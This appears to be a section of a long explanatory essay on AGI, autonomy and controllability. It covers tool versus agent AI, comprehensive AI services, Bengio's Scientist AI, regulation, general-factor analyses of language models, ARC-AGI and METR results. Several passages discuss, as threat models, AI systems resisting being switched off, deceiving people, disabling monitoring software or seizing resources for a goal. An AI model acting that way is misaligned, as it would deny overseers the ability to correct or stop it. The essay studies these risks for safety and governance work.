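In 2016, OpenAI announced its aim of building a single agent for many tasks. Its Charter, published in April 2018 according to the software developer Simon Willison, defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter does not explain why the definition includes autonomy. One likely reason is that a system can hardly outperform people at a whole job if a person still has to direct every step.

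Greg Brockman's evidence to the US Congress in June 2018 supports this interpretation. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said AGI could do work such as starting companies and making business deals, which require long series of decisions. But his "working definition" of AGI left out "highly autonomous", so OpenAI may have seen autonomy as something the work would require rather than as a separate condition.

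The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter combined broad ability with the freedom to act, the two properties that make Omohundro's robot hard to control. The Charter also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Brockman told Congress that the main danger was change too rapid for society to manage. He also warned of systems that cause harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal".

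In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive still describes the organization's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but does not define AGI.

### Two routes to a general system

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways to build a system that does many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task. The alternative is a system that can understand new tasks with little or no training on them. IMPALA, which was trained on all 57 of its Atari games, is an example of the first approach. GPT-3 was a limited example of the second, since it could learn some invented word puzzles from a few examples.

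The difference matters for control because it affects how well developers can know what a system can do. If a system can perform only the 1,000 tasks it was trained on, developers can test each one, and the system will not learn to deceive people or disable monitoring software unless its training included similar tasks. A system that generalises could acquire such abilities from training on other tasks, and its developers might not think to test for them.

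The second route is also attractive for work that is hard to practise. A program can play millions of games of Go, but nobody can found a million companies to see which strategies succeed, so a system that runs a company would have to apply what it learned elsewhere. Brockman said that attempts to solve harder problems had led OpenAI to more general learning systems. If so, developers may build general systems even when they set out to solve only one difficult problem.

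### Was the concern premature?

Some critics argued that AGI was too far away to worry about. According to IPWatchdog (2018), a US government scientist said at the 2018 hearing that many people in technology were mildly sceptical about how soon general AI would appear. Russell and colleagues had already compared safety research with home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison supports a modest investment in research only if research done so early turns out to be useful.

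OpenAI's history gives some support to both sides. Altman writes that the company's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry". But he credits that worry with leading OpenAI to release systems step by step, so that society can adapt to each one.

Critics also said that the argument described imaginary machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount that in 2015 some people argued an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. The chess robot example rebuts this objection, but only for systems that rank their actions by their long-term effect on a goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, buying more computers might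 raise a robot's chance of winning at chess in most situations but lower it if the purchase alarms the owner. Whether buying them promotes the goal then depends on which situations one considers.

Early researchers got some things wrong about the systems that followed. Omohundro expected learning and self-improvement to produce machines with an explicit formula for the value of each outcome. General systems instead came from text prediction, and developers cannot simply find such a formula in their weights or set its uncertainty to the level the off-switch game recommends. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find aspects that existing frameworks neglected. The warning about wrong objectives has held up better, because it does not depend on how a machine represents its goal.

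### Which premises later systems met

Later systems clearly had the broad competence that concerns about control had assumed. Language models are trained on text about people, money, computers and off switches. GPT-6 Astra can also install software and operate other programs, so the objection that a chess program cannot act outside chess does not apply to it.

Agents also pursue goals over many steps. The people who use them decide how much autonomy they have, since the same model can run commands freely in one harness and need approval for each command in another. Whether a system could successfully resist correction depends on what it is allowed to do as well as on its ability.

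It is less clear that current models have a lasting goal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described. A user usually gives a model a new goal with each request, and many tasks end within hours. Such goals give it much less reason to accumulate resources than a goal of winning chess games forever would. They do less to weaken the reason to avoid interruption, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system switched off halfway through even a short task cannot finish it.

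## The case for keeping systems narrow or limiting their autonomy

Concerns about control apply most to systems that combine broad abilities, freedom to act, and enough skill to achieve their goals. If developers leave out one of these, people might get most of the benefits of AI with much less danger. Some researchers would keep the general abilities but remove the power to act, while others would divide the abilities among many limited systems. The main objection is that agents will outcompete both kinds of system. Companies already sell general models as agents to millions of people.

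### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when it considered the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to ensure that a future AGI would have goals compatible with human welfare. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took it for granted that an AGI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

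Karnofsky described the difference as two short sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the existing data. Then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- **Agent:** make the same calculation. Then carry out the action.

A tool could be as general and capable as an agent because it would do the same calculation. It would also have no reason to trick the user, since it would not be instructed to make sure the action happens. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Karnofsky considered this the natural way to picture AGI because nearly all existing software could work this way. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously how AGI would develop.

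Current language models preserve part of Karnofsky's separation, since a harness can ask for approval before it runs a command. But Karnofsky also expected a tool to show its reasoning, and a language model has no list of scored options that a programmer can print. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* repeats Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might omit a drawback that matters to people. Users also tend to check a tool's output less as they come to trust it.

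### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability could instead come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing an engine part. The collection would be general because some of its services would develop new ones. If a hospital needed software for a new kind of scan, these services would collect its requirements, then build, test and deliver the software.

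A service can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. A translation system would benefit from knowing law, chemistry and history, but its only task is to translate text. Training for quality and efficiency does not reward effort spent on anything else. Drexler therefore expected that even a superintelligent translator could be safe.

He applied the same idea to a well-known example in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Real medical research consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Laws and ethics rules already require people to oversee some of them. Different systems could do these jobs without any one system having the goal of curing cancer.

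Drexler correctly expected developers to train systems centrally and release stable versions, instead of letting each copy rewrite itself. But he expected them to build broad systems mainly by joining narrower ones, whereas language models became general through one long training process. A company can still use a general model as a set of services by giving each copy a single bounded job. This limits each copy's tasks more than its abilities.

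Drexler acknowledged other weaknesses in the proposal. Services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and people could use them to build a dangerous agent on purpose. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, the means to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that removing any one of these should prevent most such dangers. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no preferences, and it could only estimate probabilities.

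The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory receives a weight proportional to

P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

so short theories that fit the data count the most. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the system averages the theories' predictions:

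P(answer) = Σ (weight of theory) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose an agent plans to change the settings at a chemical plant. One theory gives a 1% chance of an accident, and another gives 60%. They fit the data equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the first one's weight. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimated chance of an accident is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 12.8%. A system that used only the simpler theory would estimate 1%.

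Bengio and colleagues would use these estimates as a guardrail for agents. If the plant blocked any action with more than a 5% chance of causing an accident, it would reject the change based on the averaged estimate but allow it based on the single theory. To prevent forecasts from influencing the events they predict, such as elections, people could ask the Scientist AI what would happen if it did not exist.

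The Scientist AI is a research plan, and its long-term version depends on methods that researchers had tried only on short theories in specialised fields. Even if the plan works, a user could turn the system into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer and report the result back. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to check for dangerous questions and answers, but they say laws and treaties would also be needed.

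### Aguirre's three traits

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes laws to restrict systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, meaning competence at mental tasks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks these systems pose the gravest danger. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three traits, such as self-driving cars, AlphaGo and general systems that only answer questions. He calls these "Tool AI" and would regulate those with two of the traits more heavily.

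He would discourage the full combination mainly through liability. The developer of a system with all three traits would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only ordinary liability, which depends on fault.

Liability deters a company less when the harm would be more than it could pay for. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not build the agent. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only about $1 billion, and building the agent still looks profitable. Aguirre would therefore add criminal liability for some individuals, court orders to stop dangerous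 projects, and eventually a licensing system.

Aguirre would also limit computation to 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. These limits would weaken as methods improved. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years developers could do with 10²⁷ operations what had previously taken almost 10²⁹, because 2.5⁵ ≈ 98.

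### Four scales for AI agents

A law based on these traits needs some way to measure them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- **Autonomy** runs from a single automated task at level 1 to every task without oversight at level 5.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can change its surroundings. Changes to the physical world count for more than changes inside a simulation.
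- **Goal complexity** runs from a single, direct goal to goals that the agent sets for itself.
- **Generality** runs from one task, such as a single game, to every mental task that humans can do. Level 2 covers closely related tasks, and level 3 covers several different fields.

They apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
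| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than either language model. ChatGPT-3.5 is the least autonomous, yet it ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the most general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything else, partly because it can use tools.

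The ratings involve a good deal of judgment. AlphaGo gets only 3 for autonomy because people had to start and end its games and deal with technical problems, although it chose every move itself. Four hand-picked systems can show that the traits sometimes occur separately, but not how often. Aguirre suspects the traits are hard to separate at the highest levels, because a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

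Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose matching oversight to a system's profile. An agent that automates one predictable task might need only an occasional review, while a highly autonomous one might need constant monitoring and a way to override it. The same model could need different rules in different harnesses, since giving it tools changes its profile.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

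Gwern's main reply to proposals like Karnofsky's is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and would prefer a self-driving car. A company that makes a person approve every step will also be slower than one that does not.

As AI systems get faster, having a person check their work slows a job down by a larger factor. Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 30 minutes to check it. Skipping the check makes the job twice as fast. If a better program needs only 3 minutes and the check still takes 30, skipping it cuts the total from 33 minutes to 3, which is 11 times as fast.

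A person working with an AI system may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later players mostly chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

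Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, look up what it doesn't know and spend longer on hard problems. It can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than one. But this assumes that the agent has learned when acting is a mistake, whereas an assistant with no access to a bank account cannot send money to the wrong person even if its judgment is poor.

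Drexler accepted that competition would favour automatic decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He did not think this applied to strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. American nuclear strategy allows for an immediate response to an attack, but planners developed it over decades. Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents in a race for power, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop them. This means that tool AI would not stay dominant just because it was safer.

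Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. In December 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Meta offers a similar agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

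These products show that developers will turn general models into agents and that many people will try them, but they are weaker evidence that people will hand over important decisions. Users choose which accounts to connect, and the number of sign-ups does not measure how often they let an agent spend money unsupervised. Lassiter and Bent also describe a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

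### How the law uses generality

The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose AI models. According to SAIG, a website with guidance on the Act, Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however they reach the market. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says they must also be suitable for building into other systems.

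The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules took effect. They set out a two-part test, summarised in the Commission's *General FAQ*. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

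A common estimate of a model's training computation is 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens). A model with 1 billion weights would reach the threshold of 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, which had taken from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, notes that an earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²². Orrick expected the guidelines to keep changing as the technology did.

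Computation is only a rough sign of generality. A weather model could use more than 10²³ operations and still be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, while a smaller model could qualify if it were general enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the guidelines never define "significant generality". Regulators therefore face the same problem as researchers, who have no agreed way to count tasks.

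All providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documentation, though providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these. Training with more than 10²⁵ operations can put a model in a stricter category for "systemic risk", whose providers must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The definition of a general-purpose model does not depend on autonomy, so the same model qualifies whether it answers questions in a chat window or makes purchases on someone's behalf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give these two uses very different profiles.

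In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A November 2026 article in Reason magazine, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, objected that the ban would cover existing systems. The EU, by contrast, uses generality to decide which developers have extra duties.

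In November, Casar called for Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a ban need not depend on how general a system is. It could cover a specialised program that only designs neural networks, but not a chatbot that can discuss any subject.

### What narrowness does not prevent

A narrow system is unlikely to take over a company or evade its operators, but a person can still use it to do great harm. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists discard dangerous drugs, but it could also help someone search for a poison. Removing a system's autonomy doesn't prevent this misuse, because the person can carry out the last steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use even their Scientist AI to design biological weapons.

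Narrow systems can also cause harm when they act on their own. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern uses the case to show how hard it is for people to intervene when a system works much faster than they do. A drone that can only find and attack one kind of target would also be very narrow, but its mistakes could kill people. Gwern describes a US Air Force that struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that the shortage was turning human control into a formality.

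Safety can even be a reason to make a system less narrow. Although driving looks like a single task, Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough. A car that can't interpret a police officer's hand signals is narrower and more dangerous than one that can.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause damage across many parts of society. This is plausible for a system that reads scans or plays games, but one that helped someone create a contagious virus could affect every part of society at once. Aguirre therefore makes an exception to his own scheme, and would probably put an expert virology system under stricter regulation even if it was narrow and could not act by itself.

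## Do abilities rise together, and do they reach unfamiliar tasks?

A few tests are a better guide to a model's other abilities if models that score well on one test usually score well on others, and if they can handle tasks unlike those in their training. Language models' scores do tend to rise together, though this may be due more to the models' size than to a single underlying ability. The best models of late 2026 can also learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people need, but they do less well at ordinary work whose quality no program can check.

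### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects were as different as French and music. He proposed that one general ability, g, contributes to every score:

score on test j = λⱼ × g + a part specific to test j

The loading λⱼ is the strength of the link between the test and g. If the scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

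Nobody can observe g directly, so factor analysis works backwards from the correlations. Suppose that, across many models, mathematics correlates 0.72 with programming and 0.63 with reading, while programming correlates 0.56 with reading. Then

λ² for mathematics = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

which gives mathematics a loading of 0.9. Dividing its two correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for reading. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance, or spread of scores, that g explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, for an average of 65%.

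Three tests are too few to check whether one factor is enough, because a single factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the check possible. If essay writing has a loading of 0.6 and reading has a loading of 0.7, their correlation should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A measured correlation of 0.8 would mean that reading and writing share something besides g, and the analysis would need a second factor.

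### Studies of language models

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied this method to 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85% of the variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), he and the psychologist Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They again found a general factor, along with a narrower one that the knowledge and language tests shared.

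Ryan Burnell and colleagues reached a different result in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modelling. Together these explained most of the variance, but they related differently to model size and instruction tuning. The studies conflict less than they appear to, because separate factors can correlate and analysts have some freedom in choosing how many to keep.

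The research group Epoch AI uses a single dimension for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets one capability number, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, but a single C also conceals their individual strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra first on the ECI with an overall score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra's score for mathematics alone was a record 170. In software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, which reverses the overall order.

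Greg Burnham of Epoch described a similar pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Besides the dominant general dimension, he found a second one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

### Why a common factor may reflect size

Developers usually train larger models with more computation and more text, which can improve many unrelated skills at once. Consider four imaginary models:

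| Model | Size | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 40 | 50 |
| B | small | 50 | 40 |
| C | large | 80 | 90 |
| D | large | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.88, so a study of the whole group would find a strong general factor. Among models of the same size, the correlation is −1, because the better translator is always worse at arithmetic. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore still face the trade-off that Goldfeder and colleagues expect.

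Ilić found a correlation of about 0.5 between his general factor and models' number of weights, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the factor (0.5² = 0.25). But the number of weights is an incomplete measure of resources, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Many public models are also fine-tuned copies of a few base models, so hundreds of leaderboard entries may amount to far fewer independent cases.

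The choice of tests matters too. If most of them are multiple-choice questions in English, skill at answering such questions will raise nearly every score and look like general ability.

Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with scores on other tests. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, a gap that factor analysis would have missed.

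To separate shared ability from size, researchers could train many models with the same number of weights and the same computation but different mixtures of data, then evaluate them on tests that someone else chose. If the models that did best in one subject also did best in most others, a shared ability would be a good explanation. If gains in one subject came with losses elsewhere, the factor on leaderboards would mostly reflect resources. The experiments that trained Qwen and Gemma on mathematics were a small step in this direction, with mixed results.

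A cheaper check is whether an overall index predicts results on new tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, are roughly tied on the ECI. Yet Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Epoch tried them on tasks from its own work, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Correlations between existing tests reveal little about tasks that nobody has tried yet. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this more directly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same rule turns the input into the output. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, in which 0 is the background and the other digits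 are colours:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
2 0 0     2 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 4     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  2 0 0     0 3 0  →  0 3 0     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 0     0 0 0     0 3 0     1 0 0     ? ? ?
```

At least three rules fit the first example: colour the left column, colour the whole column that contains the coloured cell, or extend the coloured cell down to the bottom edge. The second example rules out the first two, because the left column and the cell above the 3 stay empty. In the test, the 4 therefore extends downwards and the 1 stays where it is. The answer's rows are 0 0 4, 0 0 4 and 1 0 4.

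Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and much less obvious rules. Each has its own rule, so remembering one solution does not solve the next. They require no language or specialist facts, only ideas that children usually acquire before age four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The winner of that year's competition generated large amounts of artificial practice data and scored 24%, spending $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The two systems were tested on different sets of hidden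 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and had very different budgets.

Even when the test puzzles are secret, a developer can make thousands of similar ones for a system to practice on. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI reasoning still depended on how well the training covered a subject, and that this had created new forms of benchmark contamination. Some of the skill that systems show on these tests may therefore come from practice on similar puzzles rather than from an ability to solve unfamiliar ones.

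### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. The player knows which actions are available but has to discover what they do and what the goal is. In the game cd82, for example, one action rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it to recreate a pattern at the top left of the screen. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

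In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of their play. Most often, the models identified what an action did but did not use this to work out how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified how to rotate the bucket by its fourth step and had detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

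The models also confused new games with familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and they sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered from this mistake.

Scores then rose very quickly. These are some of the results from 2026, in per cent:

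| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 or 99.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

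Models that do well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 often do poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet scored 70 points higher on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, GPT-5.6 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. However, every model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3 scored at least 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

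One likely reason is that a puzzle supplies the examples needed to infer the rule, whereas in a game the player has to decide what to try and remember what happened.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A game can last for hundreds of actions, so the harness has to carry information between requests to the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning as well, and to compress long conversations.

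ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across reasoning settings, including "none". The adapter does not contain the rules of any game, so much of Astra's trouble with the Standard harness probably came from losing track of its earlier work rather than from an inability to learn the games.

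The adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people do not forget what they were thinking after every move. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same simple interface. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under those conditions. Chollet, who co-founded the organisation, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects a harness designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

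Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. Other models' low scores may also understate what they could do with better memory. OpenAI said that two extra settings were enough to lift GPT-5.6 Sol above Opus 5, and a harness from Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

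### The comparison with people

The human results come from 458 members of the public who visited a test centre in San Francisco. Each had one attempt at a game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

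The human baseline is higher than a typical person's ability because it excludes people who failed. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. In the game bp35, 2 of 14 people finished.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This matters for the view that generality is efficient learning, because each action is a piece of experience. Chollet and his colleagues had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. People did cost less, however. They received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it, while the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games.

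ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are narrower than that, with a limited format, fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's success is good evidence that a model can learn a new game of this kind, but not that it can learn a job.

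The hidden games were also more familiar in September than in spring. By then the public games had been online for months, and people and programs had played them more than a million times. Developers could have trained their systems on similar games. The rise from under 1% to 100% could reflect a better ability to learn, practice with the format, or both.

### How long a task models can complete

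METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. It may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, since the hours measure how long a person would take.

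The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which often come from only a few people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

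Most of METR's tasks involve software, so a longer horizon is better evidence of growing software ability than of generality. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when testers judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. A program might pass all its automatic tests but be too badly organised to use.

METR's November update included some tasks requiring judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

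### Ordinary work without a clear right answer

Epoch AI has tested models on work its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that depended on judgment.

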